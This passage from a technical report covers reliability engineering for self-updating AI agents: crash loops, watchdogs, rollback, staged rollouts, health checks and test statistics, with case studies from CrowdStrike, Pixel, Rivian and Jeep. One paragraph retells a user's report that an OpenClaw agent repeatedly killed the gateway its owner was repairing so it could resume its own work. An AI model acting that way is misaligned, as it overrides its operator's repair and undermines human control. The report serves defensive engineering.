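Many faults in an agent will appear too slowly to trigger a limit of five starts in 10 seconds. A harness might start normally and crash only when a job scheduled for every ten minutes calls a broken tool. After the owner's first repair in the earlier OpenClaw case, the gateway ran for only about three seconds before crashing, but even crashes that far apart would not reach the limit.

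A slow watchdog can prevent the restart counter from detecting a crash loop. If an update makes the OpenClaw gateway's main thread hang at every start, the separate watchdog thread kills it after five minutes each time. The failures are then more than five minutes apart, so the breaker can't trip. Android had a very similar problem. Zimuzo explains in *Attempt native rollback for frequent crashes before boot completed* that Android attempted a rollback after four crashes in four minutes. When two parts of the core process were each waiting for the other, Android took at least a minute to detect this and crash, so the crashes were too far apart to trigger a rollback. The fix was to count every crash before the phone finishes starting, however long that takes.

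An agent's supervisor could do the same after an update, counting every crash until the new version passes its health check. The U-Boot counter described earlier works roughly like this, with no time window. The health check has to come late enough to cover the agent's normal work. If the supervisor resets the counter as soon as the gateway accepts a connection, the six-minute fault still won't trigger the restart limit.

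OpenClaw records its last ten unexpected exits, including those from slow loops. Its repair command warns if any occurred in the past 24 hours, or if three or more occurred in the past week. These warnings don't trigger a repair, but an operator who reads them would notice the six-minute fault.

Updates can also remove restart limits. *Upgrade Hygiene* (solomonneas.dev, 2026), one user's account of OpenClaw versions from January to May 2026, reports that updates rewrote the file that tells systemd how to run the gateway and dropped the user's own restart settings. OpenClaw now says that updates refresh the file it generates and leave separate override files to the operator, so custom limits probably belong in an override file.

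### Live processes that make no progress

An engineer usually knows how often each task on an embedded device should run, but an agent's next step may take a second or an hour. A model can also reason for several minutes without visible output, which may look the same from outside as a dropped connection.

If a watchdog allows five minutes of silence and a hard task needs ten minutes of silent reasoning, the watchdog stops the task halfway. The harness restarts the task, which still needs ten minutes, so the watchdog stops it again. This puts a healthy agent in a crash loop. A longer timeout fixes this case but leaves an agent with a broken connection idle for longer.

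It helps to set separate timeouts for the harness and its model calls. The harness can check in with a supervisor every few seconds, even while it waits for the model, because its loop should never be blocked for long. Each model call can have a much longer deadline, based on the model and the task. If the provider sends any signal during silent reasoning, the harness can use it to extend the deadline. The supervisor can then restart a dead harness within a minute without killing every slow model call.

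Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes limits based on progress for Think, the company's framework for chat agents. After an interruption, Think tries to continue the reply. If there is no progress for five minutes or after ten attempts, it gives up and shows the user an error message. Any progress resets both limits, so an agent can work on a reply for as long as it keeps making progress, even if server restarts interrupt it several times.

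The weakness is that Think measures progress in pieces of text and tool use, so an agent that reads the same file a hundred times appears to be making progress. Cloudflare provides a cap on the total work after an interruption, but it is off by default. Developers can also add their own rule, such as a spending limit, which Think checks from the second recovery attempt onwards. A spending limit is crude, but it stops an agent that keeps working without making real progress.

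A second model could read the agent's log and look for loops, which are hard to detect with a simple counter, but each run costs money and the model can mistake slow work for a loop. *When your agent becomes the thing you need to debug* (claudenews, 2026) comments on one user's OpenClaw setup, in which scheduled watchdog jobs used 1,340 agent turns in a week, or about one every seven and a half minutes. An ordinary program can check whether a process is running at almost no cost. It would be cheaper to run such a program continuously, outside the gateway, and call a model only when something looks wrong, for example when the agent has made the same tool call five times in a row.

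### Resuming the work that caused the crash

Restarting an ordinary program usually ends whatever it was doing, but an agent's conversation is stored on disk, and many harnesses automatically resume interrupted work after a restart. If that work caused the crash, the agent may repeat it.

claudenews discusses one user's OpenClaw setup, originally described in the post *upgrading and recovering my self-hosted openclaw agent + telegram bot*. While the user was trying to repair the system, the agent resumed its interrupted work each time the gateway came back up, then killed the gateway again so that it could continue. This is one user's account, retold by a commentator, but the way OpenClaw handles restarts makes it plausible.

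When OpenClaw's gateway shuts down cleanly, it records which sessions were working, and at the next start it sends each one a message to resume. After a crash, it looks for unfinished work and resumes it in much the same way. Suppose an agent's task is to install an update and restart the gateway. The restart interrupts the task, so the agent's record ends with a restart and no confirmation that it succeeded. When the agent resumes, it may decide it still has to restart the gateway.

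The resume message tells the agent to check the current state of files, processes and outside actions before repeating anything. That should prevent many such loops, especially with a capable model, but it relies on the agent's judgement just after something has gone wrong. OpenClaw warns that it can't guarantee an action happens exactly once.

The crash-loop breaker may not help here either, because it counts only unclean starts, and a start after an orderly stop is clean. The breaker can trip if the agent kills the gateway abruptly, but if the agent uses the proper restart command, it can restart the gateway every minute while the count stays at zero. To catch this, a supervisor has to count all restarts, or at least all those that an agent requests.

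OpenClaw's July 2026 version had stricter limits on resuming than the current one. It tried to resume interrupted work up to three times, with growing delays. For subagents (agents started by another agent), it dropped work interrupted more than two hours earlier and set aside any session that repeatedly failed to recover. The current version is simpler and sends one resume message per restart. If another restart interrupts the resumed work, the agent gets another message.

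The current version has a feature that suits rollbacks. The program that starts the gateway can give it a label, and the gateway resumes only work that began under the same label. A supervisor that has just restored an old version could start it with a new label, so that none of the interrupted work resumes. Users would have to request their unfinished tasks again, but that is a minor inconvenience if one of those tasks broke the gateway.

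Think deals with a smaller part of the problem, repeated tool calls. If an interruption leaves a tool call without a result, Think marks the call as failed before it contacts the model again, so that the model doesn't silently repeat it. The model can still repeat the call after seeing the error. The error also doesn't show whether the original call took effect, so the model may report that a message or payment failed when it went through.

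A supervisor could also keep a restart count for each task. Whenever the gateway went down, the supervisor would add one to the count of every task that was running, and leave a task paused once its count reached three. This would also pause harmless tasks that happened to be running each time, but a person could resume the paused tasks one by one to see which brought the gateway down.

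## What update failures on phones, vehicles and computers show

Spare copies, trial starts and restart limits are meant to keep a bad update from disabling a device. Updates still disable phones, cars and computers, and the best-documented cases show which faults get past these defences. It is harder to tell how often this happens, because when makers report a failed update, they often leave out how many devices it affected.

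### What the published figures count

As of May 2017, according to Android, 95% of Pixel owners were running the latest security update a month after its release, compared with 87% of Nexus owners. The Pixel had A/B updates, while the Nexus, Google's earlier line of phones, overwrote its system in place.

These percentages measure adoption, so the remaining 5% and 13% include phones whose owners postponed the update and phones that were switched off, as well as any that broke. Nexus owners had more reason to postpone because they couldn't use their phones during the installation. The Pixel was also less than a year old, and people with new phones may update more readily. Android gives no rate for bricking, but describes in-place updates that failed partway as usually leaving the phone unusable.

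Recent statements from phone makers are no more precise. PhoneArena's *Latest OxygenOS updates turn OnePlus phones into bricks* reports that OnePlus paused two updates because of restart and boot problems on "a small number of devices". OnePlus did not say how many devices were affected or how many had received the updates, so the failure rate cannot be calculated.

Car makers have to be more specific, because a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, states how many vehicles it covers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-783* (2024) concerns Rivian's electric trucks, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) concerns a plug-in hybrid Jeep. Rivian's head of software, Wassym Bensaid, also told the news site Electrek what share of the fleet was affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates how many computers were affected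 in the largest case, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

| Update | Reported number | Share, and of what |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | Under 1% of all Windows machines |
| Rivian, November 2023 | 1,463 vehicles | About 3% of Rivian's consumer vehicles; 100% of those that installed the update |
| Jeep Wrangler 4xe, October 2025 | 24,238 vehicles | 100% of the recalled vehicles have the fault; the regulator had received over 200 complaints, or about 1% of that number |

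Rivian's update failed on 100% of the trucks that installed it, but on only 3% of the whole fleet, because Rivian cancelled the release within two hours. Microsoft's percentage is less useful because its denominator includes all the home computers that have never run CrowdStrike's software.

The closest thing to a general failure rate is almost 20 years old. Crameri, Knežević and colleagues (2007), in *Staged Deployment in Mirage, an Integrated Software Upgrade Testing and Distribution System*, surveyed 50 system administrators, most of whom had more than five years' experience. The administrators estimated the share of upgrades that caused problems, with a mean of 8.6% and a median of 5%. Of those surveyed, 48% had seen problems get through their initial testing, and 18% reported catastrophic failures.

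These estimates come from volunteers on three mailing lists and forums, and Crameri and colleagues didn't intend a rigorous survey. A "problem" could also be as minor as an overwritten password. The 8.6% therefore doesn't show how often an update bricks a machine.

### CrowdStrike's data file

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors a company's computers for attacks. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, includes a driver that runs inside the core of Windows, where a crash takes down the whole machine.

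CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It released new code in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out files of detection rules to respond quickly to new kinds of attack. These files went out without a staged rollout, even to customers who had chosen to stay behind on code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes them as configuration data rather than code.

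CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released in February 2024, which introduced a new type of rule. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule of the type accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked it up. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

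Several checks had missed the mismatch:

- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted anything in the 21st field.
- A stress test in March used a rule designed to match any value.
- Four earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines.
- The program that validated each file before release assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, as the definition said.

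CrowdStrike released the July file because the validator had approved it and earlier releases had worked. If the company had first loaded the file on a single test machine running the real sensor, that machine would very likely have crashed, since the fault needed no rare conditions.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it reached about 8.5 million computers. Withdrawing it protected machines that hadn't yet connected, but did little for those already crashing. The driver loads early in startup, so a machine could crash again before downloading the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a manual workaround for computers that couldn't stay online long enough. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of sensors were connecting again, which is close to normal because the number of connections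 varies by about 1% from week to week.

The same statement says that a computer can normally hold several versions of the file in one folder, so many of the crashing machines may also have had an older, harmless version. If they had been set to return to that version after a few failed starts, much as a bootloader returns to the old slot, they could have recovered without a visit from a technician.

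CrowdStrike has since corrected the count, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and begun releasing rule files in stages. Customers can now choose when and where to install these files.

Whether an update changed code or configuration was a poor guide to its risk. An operator who tests every edit to an agent's harness code but lets the agent change its own settings freely has the same gap in testing. In the earlier case, a settings file brought down the OpenClaw gateway without any change to its code.

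### Phones that failed after the trial start

Many Pixel phones got stuck after the March 2026 update, even though they have two slots and a trial start. Some froze on the startup logo, and others restarted as soon as the owner entered the PIN. The problem affected models from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Смартфони Google Pixel перестали працювати після оновлення* (2026).

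The second group suggests how a fault can get past the A/B scheme. A phone checks its new slot and marks it successful early in startup, while much of the owner's data stays encrypted until the PIN unlocks it. If the phone crashes only after unlocking, the bootloader has already stopped counting startup attempts. Google was still investigating the cause in June, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It also doesn't cover the phones that froze on the logo, unless they had already started successfully at least once.

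Recovery was slow. PhoneArena reports that owners who could reach recovery mode could erase the phone and start again, but they lost their data. Many couldn't reach it. Notebookcheck's *Google Pixel March 2026 update reportedly causes some devices to bootloop* reports that Google acknowledged the problem and promised a fix, but InternetUA reports that the fix released in May helped only a limited number of owners. An ordinary update can't reach a phone that never finishes starting. By June, Google was asking owners to contact its support staff individually for help, because the repair depended on where each phone got stuck (Diaz, 2026, *Get out of the loop*).

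The only public measure of scale is the number of comments on Google's issue tracker, which had passed 800. This number can't be turned into a failure rate because some owners will have commented several times and many more won't have commented.

Fairphone, a Dutch maker of repairable phones, reacted faster to a similar problem. It released an update for the Fairphone 4 on 23 December 2025 and paused it within about a day, according to Android Authority's *That's not fair*. One owner downloaded the update before bed and restarted the phone in the morning, after which it seemed completely dead.

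In *Software Update*, the Fairphone forum thread about this release, owners discuss phones that installed the update successfully and then died at a later restart. One owner had restarted two or three times without trouble, and another was avoiding a restart because the phone still worked. If these accounts are right, the update would have passed a trial that ended at the first successful start, even on phones that later failed. Pausing the release did not help people who had already installed it.

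A factory reset is a weak remedy for such faults because it usually leaves the installed system in place. Android Authority's *Galaxy S22 owners are dealing with endless boot loops* (2026) reports that some Galaxy S22 phones restarted endlessly after Samsung's February 2026 update, and that neither a reset nor recovery mode fixed them consistently. When every software remedy fails, the maker has to replace the hardware. Ars Technica's *Firmware update bricks Hue Bridge Pro devices; Philips gives free replacements* (2026) reports that Philips replaced smart-lighting hubs disabled by a June 2026 firmware update.

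### Vehicles repaired from a distance

In November 2023, Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificate because someone selected the wrong link at the final step. The correct version had run for over a month on at least 1,000 test vehicles. Bensaid told Electrek that the installation hung before it could finish, which disabled most of the infotainment system. Rivian had tried the faulty build on at least two trucks, but those were developers' vehicles, which the wrong certificate didn't affect.

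The regulator treated the failure as a safety defect because the infotainment screen also controls the windscreen defroster. Rivian knew of no crashes or injuries.

In early reports, some owners described their trucks as bricked, while others still had a working instrument display and camera. Rivian considered towing vehicles to a service centre or sending out mechanics, and 404 Media initially reported that the trucks would need physical repair. But the systems that drive the truck and the connection to the owner's phone app still worked, and Rivian used these to send a repair for the corrupted software. It released the repair on 15 November, two days after the faulty update, and all 1,463 vehicles had it by 19 November.

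Two lessons from this case apply to agents. First, a test result applies only to the exact version tested, so the program that activates a new harness should compare the harness's hash with the one recorded at the test. Second, Rivian could repair the trucks remotely only because the update had not affected a separate system. CrowdStrike's customers had no equivalent system on most of their machines.

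The Jeep fault was more dangerous because it appeared during driving. FCA US, Chrysler's parent company in the US, had sent new software to the module that handles the car's wireless connection. After the update, incomplete communication between this module and the processor that controls the hybrid drive could make the processor reset. A reset on the road can cut power to the wheels without warning.

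Drivers found the fault before FCA US did. The earliest customer report in the company's later count dates from 10 October 2025. On 14 October, the regulator called FCA US about more than 200 complaints, and the company opened an investigation that day. It decided on a recall two days later. While engineers worked on a permanent fix for the cars, FCA US changed a policy on its servers to prevent the loss of power. The company knew of no accidents.

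In the Jeep case, the restart itself was the hazard, although restarting a component is often the right response to a fault. A milder version of this risk arises when an agent's supervisor restarts a harness in the middle of a payment or a database change. The Jeep update also broke a component that nobody had updated, so a health check limited to the changed part would have passed.

### Causes across many upgrades

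Individual cases get attention because they are unusual. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) covers a broader sample of 123 failures from the bug trackers of eight widely used systems that store or process data across many computers, including Cassandra, Kafka and HDFS. The researchers picked cases at random from reports that mentioned upgrades, and at least two people examined each one.

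They counted only failures that come from the act of upgrading, such as a clash between the old and new versions. If a bug would also appear on a fresh installation of the new version, they left it out. The causes were:

| Cause | Share of the 123 failures |
|---|---|
| The old and new versions disagree about data or messages | 63% |
| The upgrade procedure interferes with normal operation | 33% |
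| A setting that used to work no longer does | 3% |
| A library no longer works with the program | 2% |

In the largest group, 60% of the clashes involved stored data and 40% involved messages between computers running different versions. In one case, the old version of Mesos, a program that distributes work among computers, saved its state without an ID field that the new version expected. Every upgraded worker crashed when it tried to load its saved state.

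The second group includes a timeout problem in HDFS, a distributed file system. HDFS waited 30 seconds for a storage computer to restart, which was long enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade. It therefore marked the upgrading computer as permanently bad and stopped sending it copies of new data. A watchdog that allows an agent's harness 30 seconds to start may similarly reject a good version that needs a minute to convert its files the first time it runs.

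Upgrade failures were unusually severe, with 67% affecting all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in an earlier study of bugs in general. Some of these systems had a standby for their main computer, but when an upgrade fault crashed the main one, the standby took over, hit the same fault, and crashed too.

Zhang and colleagues found that 63% of the failures whose timing they could establish were discovered after release. Yet most would have been easy to reproduce, since nearly 90% happened every time under the same conditions, none needed more than three computers, and half appeared under standard stress tests with default settings. Developers had missed them because their usual tests ran one version at a time. Researchers are still working on this problem. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches for clashes between data formats during upgrades of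 storage systems.

None of these percentages gives the chance that an upgrade will fail, because the sample contains only failures. It probably also misses cases in which a user went back to the old version without reporting the problem. Bug trackers also record software faults much better than mistakes by the people installing the software. *Why do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* (Dumitraş, 2009) attributes most upgrade failures to mistakes in procedure, such as leaving out a step, doing it wrongly, or doing steps in the wrong order. Rivian's wrong link was a mistake of this kind, and would be unlikely to appear in a sample of software bugs.

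The 50 administrators whom Crameri and colleagues surveyed ranked the causes of failed updates but did not estimate each cause's share. Broken dependencies, removed features and bugs were nearly tied for first, ahead of conflicts with old settings and faulty packaging. Several of these causes depend on how the user's machine differs from the maker's. Half of the administrators had a test environment, but only four had one with the same configuration as their real machines.

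### Staged rollout

Makers can't reproduce every customer's machine in testing, so many use staged rollouts. They send an update to a small share of machines first and widen the release only if those machines keep working properly.

Suppose an update bricks 0.1% of the devices that install it. If ten million devices install it at once, it bricks 10,000. If the maker releases it to 1% of them first, it reaches 100,000 devices and bricks about 100. If the maker notices and stops there, the other 9,900 devices that a full release would have bricked keep working.

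The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If each device fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure among n devices is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the 0.1% fault, this gives:

| Devices in the first stage | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

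The maker also has to find out about the failures. A bricked phone stops reporting to the maker, but so does a working phone that its owner has switched off. CrowdStrike's count of connected sensors varies by about 1% from week to week, so the company would miss a fault that took 0.1% of machines offline unless it looked specifically at machines that had just received an update.

Each stage must also last long enough for the fault to appear. The Fairphone failures occurred at a later restart, so a one-hour stage might have ended before most owners restarted their phones.

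Update failures tend to cluster on machines with the same model, settings or installed software, so if the first stage of a rollout is made up of similar machines, it can miss a fault. Crameri and colleagues designed Mirage to deal with this. It groups machines by their software and settings, and one or more representatives of each group test the update before the rest of the group gets it.

The Mirage study simulated an update for 100,000 machines in 20 equal groups. One fault affected 15% of the machines, and two others affected one group each. When every machine tested the update at once, 25,000 ran into a fault. When Mirage updated the groups one at a time and waited for a fix after each failure, three machines ran into a fault, one for each fault. The simulation assumed that the tests never missed a fault and that the machines were grouped almost perfectly, so the gap would be smaller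 in practice.

Releasing an upgrade in stages delays it. In the simulation, downloading and testing took 15 units of time, and each fix took 500. Groups late in the queue had to wait for every earlier fix, even if none of the faults affected them. Crameri and colleagues therefore suggest skipping the stages for simple, urgent upgrades such as security patches. CrowdStrike likewise sent its rule files to everyone at once to avoid delay. The July fault crashed machines soon after they received the file, so even a ten-minute first stage could have exposed it, and that delay would have been small compared with the outage.

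### Failed upgrades of agents

Published accounts of agent upgrades in the field describe single incidents and give no failure rate. The Darwin Gödel Machine had 39 failures in 80 new versions, but it is a research prototype, so this doesn't show how often upgrades fail in everyday use.

Two first-hand reports from 2026 show what can go wrong with an update, though both involve new versions from the software's makers rather than edits an agent wrote.

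Cai (2026), in *When Startup Checks Lie*, describes an OpenClaw upgrade that installed and restarted cleanly and passed its immediate health checks. Under real use, calls to the model timed out repeatedly, both in ordinary replies and in a task that used several models. Cai went back to the previous version without knowing the cause, and the timeouts stopped. During the rollback, a checking program warned that files were missing. Cai compared the installation with the official package and found that the older version had never contained those files. An automatic supervisor that acted on the warning might have abandoned a rollback that was working.

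*We upgraded the wrong copy of Claude Code* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes an upgrade that succeeded on a copy the agent didn't use. The machine had three installations of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The update command upgraded one, while the agent's background service kept running another. Alfred and Bob checked the version in a terminal and saw the new number, but it was the version of the upgraded copy, not the one the service was running. Here the right version went to the wrong place, whereas Rivian released the wrong build after testing the right one. In both cases, checking the version actually running would have exposed the error.

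### Finding a fleet for an agent

A staged rollout can limit an update that bricks devices to the first 1% of them. An agent that edits only itself doesn't have this protection, because the one machine it edits is the whole population.

Frequent edits make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has an independent 0.1% chance of bricking a phone or agent that has no recovery path. A phone that gets 12 updates a year has a 98.8% chance of surviving the year. An agent that edits itself ten times a day makes 3,650 edits a year, and its chance of surviving them all is 0.999^3650, or about 2.6%.

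A self-editing agent has to work in only one environment, so it doesn't need the variety that gives a phone maker's large fleet much of its value. Its operator can copy that environment, including the settings and stored data, and try the edit there. Few of the administrators in the 2007 survey had a test machine that matched the real one so closely. Most of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' sample happened every time and needed only one or two computers, so the operator should be able to catch many such faults by starting a single copy with the old version's data and then switching it to the new version.

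Rare faults are harder to catch. With ten copies, a fault must affect about 26% of runs for the operator to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 100 copies, it must affect about 3%. Some rarer faults will reach the live agent, and the operator has to rely on rollback when they do.

Some operators already run many copies of one agent and could test an update on a few of them first. A company with several hundred copies of a customer-service agent, for example, could give a new version to five of them for a day before releasing it more widely. OpenClaw's makers could likewise send each release to a few users first. This works less well once each copy has edited itself, because an update's success on one copy is then little evidence that it will work on the others. The operator could group copies with similar settings, as Mirage does, or let copies propose edits but have all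 of them run the same approved version.

An operator with only one agent can instead split the agent's work between the old and new versions, for example by sending the new version one task in 20. If the agent handles 200 tasks a day, the new version gets ten. A fault that breaks every third task would show up within a day or so, but one that breaks one task in 1,000 would probably go unnoticed for months. The operator can also replay old tasks on the new version, which is quicker but leaves out anything that has changed since.

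Copies must be separate enough that a trial can't disable the live agent. Alfred and Bob learned this when they started a second Claude Code process from inside their running agent to check its instructions. The new process loaded the same Telegram plugin and most likely took over the bot's connection, though they haven't reproduced the fault to confirm this. The live agent stopped receiving messages until they restarted its service. On the next attempt, they switched off the chat plugins in the second process, and the live agent stayed connected. But a trial without chat plugins can't show whether a new version breaks them, so testing them requires a separate bot account.

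## Deciding which version counts as good

A rollback restores the version that the supervisor has labeled last-known-good, so it is only as reliable as the health check used to assign that label. If the check only confirms that the process starts, the supervisor may give the label to a version that starts but then does nothing useful.

### A bad version with a good label

From Windows NT to Windows 7, someone whose computer wouldn't start could open a menu and choose Last Known Good Configuration. Windows then loaded an earlier copy of the settings that control its drivers and services. It updated this copy after every successful start. A start counted as successful if services had started without a serious error and a user had logged on.

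Suppose someone installs a faulty network driver and restarts the computer. If the driver crashes Windows before anyone can log on, loading the saved copy fixes the problem because the copy predates the installation. But if the driver crashes Windows two minutes after logon, Windows has already replaced the saved copy with settings that include the driver, so loading it causes the same crash. The Pixel phones that restarted after their owners entered the PIN may have failed in a similar way.

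Windows also let administrators replace the logon test with their own program, which could wait until the computer was doing its real job before counting the startup as good. This approach is better for an agent too, because a successful start is weak evidence that the agent can work.

OpenClaw's gateway saves a last-known-good copy of its configuration file after each successful start, much as Windows did with its settings. If an agent editing the file gets one digit of its owner's phone number wrong, the file is still valid and the gateway still starts, so the next restart puts the wrong number into the saved copy. The error locks the owner out, and restoring that copy won't let them back in.

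The gateway does refuse to update the saved copy in some suspicious cases, such as when the file contains asterisks where a password should be. This could happen if an agent read a censored version and wrote it back. The gateway also refuses if someone outside OpenClaw has sharply shortened the file. A later, harmless edit to the shortened file doesn't count as approval of the missing settings, so the intact copy survives. OpenClaw also blocks its own tools from shrinking the file by more than half unless the request explicitly allows it.

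OpenClaw restores the saved copy only when someone runs its repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`. If the file is invalid at startup, the gateway tries a fixed set of conversions for outdated settings and exits if the result is still invalid. If an edit makes the file invalid while the gateway is running, the gateway ignores the edit and keeps its current settings, so the agent works normally until the next restart, which may be weeks later.

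OpenClaw's *Config validation and probes* explains that a gateway started from a terminal can offer to run the repair and try again once, while one started in the background only prints the command. The repair command OpenClaw now ships first tries to convert a readable file to the current format, and uses the saved copy only if that fails. It keeps the broken file under another name so the owner can recover any useful settings.

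Restoring the copy automatically could undo intended changes along with the error. If the owner removes a former colleague from the list of people who may message the agent, and makes a typing error elsewhere in the file, an automatic restore would let the colleague back in without telling anyone. Without automatic restores, though, an unattended gateway stays down until someone runs the restore command. An outside supervisor could run it after a few failed starts and send the owner a list of the settings that changed.

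### Previous versions and baselines

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends rolling back to a baseline, a version the team has deliberately designated as known to be good. The version just before the failed update might be only an hour old and not yet have been shown to work reliably.

The following example shows how the two can differ:

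| Version | What the operator knows about it |
|---|---|
| 40 | Completed a large set of known tasks, then worked for a week without trouble |
| 41 | Started and answered a test message |
| 42 | Started and answered a test message |
| 43 | Crashes at startup |

When version 43 crashes, version 42 is the previous version and, because it passed the quick check, also the last-known-good version. Version 40 is the baseline. If version 41 broke a tool that the agent uses once a month, going back to version 42 stops the crashes but leaves the tool broken. Going back to version 40 fixes both problems but discards anything useful in versions 41 and 42.

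AWS advises teams to restore the baseline unless they have explicitly promoted a later version. That is sensible for a company that changes its agent every few weeks, but if an agent edits itself ten times a day, restoring a week-old baseline would discard about 70 edits, and the old code may no longer work with the agent's current data. It seems better to try the last-known-good version when an agent crashes straight after an update, and to use the baseline when performance has declined and it is unclear when the decline began.

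AWS also recommends recording a change description, an author and the test results with each version, so that an operator can see why a version has its label. It sets a target of restoring a baseline in under five minutes and advises teams to rehearse this every quarter. Rehearsals also show whether the baseline still works, since a version that passed every test can later fail without any change to its code if a provider withdraws its model or an access token expires.

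### Levels of health check

A health check for an agent can stop at any of five levels. Each row of this table catches faults that the rows above it miss:

| Level | Example of a test | Faults it catches | A fault that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| It builds | Load every module and validate the configuration | Syntax errors, missing imports, unknown settings | A crash during startup |
| It starts | Check that the process is still running after a minute | Early crashes | A stuck main loop |
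| It answers | Send a request to its network port | Many hangs, a port that another program has taken | An invalid model key |
| It reaches its model | Send a normal prompt through the harness and wait for the reply | Invalid keys, wrong model names, rejected requests | A broken tool |
| It completes known tasks | Run tasks whose correct results the operator knows | Broken tools, a large drop in performance | A fault in work that the tasks don't cover |

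Testing whether a version builds, starts and answers takes seconds or minutes and costs almost nothing. Testing a model call also costs little, but running a set of tasks can take hours. A supervisor can therefore run these tests in order and stop at the first failure.

The model test has to resemble real work. OpenClaw warns that some models running on a user's own computer answer a tiny test request but crash on an ordinary agent prompt, which is much longer and includes tool descriptions. The test should also cover each agent separately, because after an owner renews a login, one agent may still have an old copy of the credentials, and its calls will fail while the others' succeed.

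A model call can fail because the provider has an outage, in which case a supervisor that rolls back at the first error will reject a good update. The supervisor can avoid this by making the same call from the old version. If both calls fail, the new version probably isn't the cause, and the supervisor can postpone the decision.

One of the known tasks for an agent that edits itself should be to edit a copy of its own code, since 39 of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 new versions had lost this ability. Another should start with a message sent from outside through the chat service the owner uses, because an agent that has blocked its owner's number can still complete every task that starts inside the harness.

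### What OpenClaw checks after an update

OpenClaw's updater tests thoroughly whether a new version builds, starts and responds. According to OpenClaw's *How an update runs*, the old gateway keeps working while the updater validates the new version's configuration and plugins and tests any data conversions on copies. The updater then starts a trial gateway with copied settings and data, and gives it five minutes to report that it has started and is ready. The trial gateway's chat channels and scheduled jobs stay off, which should prevent it from taking over the live agent's connections.

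If the trial succeeds, the updater switches versions and checks the live gateway. The gateway must be running on its own port, pass a series of 12 health probes, report the expected version and build, and have its plugins and chat channels ready. A build check like this would catch an update that went to the wrong copy, as in the Claude Code case.

As noted earlier, none of these checks calls a model. OpenClaw's *Rollback and recovery* states that the same is true when the updater rolls back and verifies the restored version. Besides a bad model key, an update can therefore pass if it leaves the agent with:

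- the name of a model that no longer exists
- requests in a format that the provider doesn't accept
- model calls that time out under normal use, as in Cai's upgrade
- instructions that make the agent worse at its job

Leaving the model out keeps the check fast, free and unaffected by provider outages. But the updater already calls a model when it tries to repair a new version that failed validation, so a single test call should be easy to add. Until then, an operator can send the agent a real task after each update and treat the update as unconfirmed until the agent completes it.

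### How many test runs are enough

An agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single pass is weak evidence. Suppose a new version fails one task in five. The chance that it passes three in a row is

0.8³ = 0.512, or 51%.

MOSS confirms a new version after three successful checks in a row. Those checks test whether the program is responding, and three may be enough for that. If the checks tested how well an agent works, requiring three passes would fail to catch this version about half the time.

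An operator who wants that chance below 5% needs 14 passes in a row. But a version that succeeds 95% of the time would pass this stricter test only 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴). Requiring an unbroken run of successes works for faults that appear every time but measures intermittent ones poorly.

It is better to compare success rates. If the old version succeeds with probability p₁ and the new one with probability p₂, the number of runs that each version needs is roughly

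n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 set the error rates. With these values, the test wrongly flags 5% of new versions that are as good as the old one, and it misses 20% of those that have fallen to p₂. For an old version that succeeds 90% of the time, the formula gives:

| New version's success rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
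| 80% | 155 |
| 85% | 538 |
| 88% | about 3,000 |
| 89% | about 11,600 |

If each run takes five minutes, 155 runs take about 13 hours. An agent that edits itself ten times a day would need 1,550 runs of new versions daily, and most operators won't pay to keep the necessary five or six copies running around the clock.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because it controls for differences in difficulty. Suppose the new version fails and the old one succeeds on 12% of all tasks, while the reverse happens on 2%. The success rate still drops by ten percentage points, but about 85 tasks are enough to detect the drop with the same error rates.

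Small losses are the hardest to detect. If an agent makes ten edits in a day and each lowers its success rate by one percentage point, the rate falls from 90% to 80%. Detecting any one of those drops by comparing a version with the one before it would take over 11,000 runs. Detecting the full drop by comparing the tenth version with the baseline takes only 155. This is a strong reason to keep a fixed baseline, even if the agent never has to return to it.

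An operator could run the quicker checks after every edit and the full set of tasks once a day. If the day's last version does worse than the baseline, the operator can test the versions in between to find where the drop began. If it does at least as well, it becomes a candidate for the next baseline.

A version can also build its record during real work. If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 300 tasks without a failure, that limit is 1%. While the new version runs, the supervisor should keep the old last-known-good version until the new one has completed the number of failure-free tasks the operator chose.

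### Testing every edit against old sessions

Few operators can do hundreds of runs for each edit, so the gate that Tayebati and colleagues built uses at most five. They compared 16 pairs of agents, one with the gate and one without, using four models and four sets of tasks that involved apps, a command line and customer service. Both agents in a pair used the same model and got the same tasks in the same order, and each attempted every task four times.

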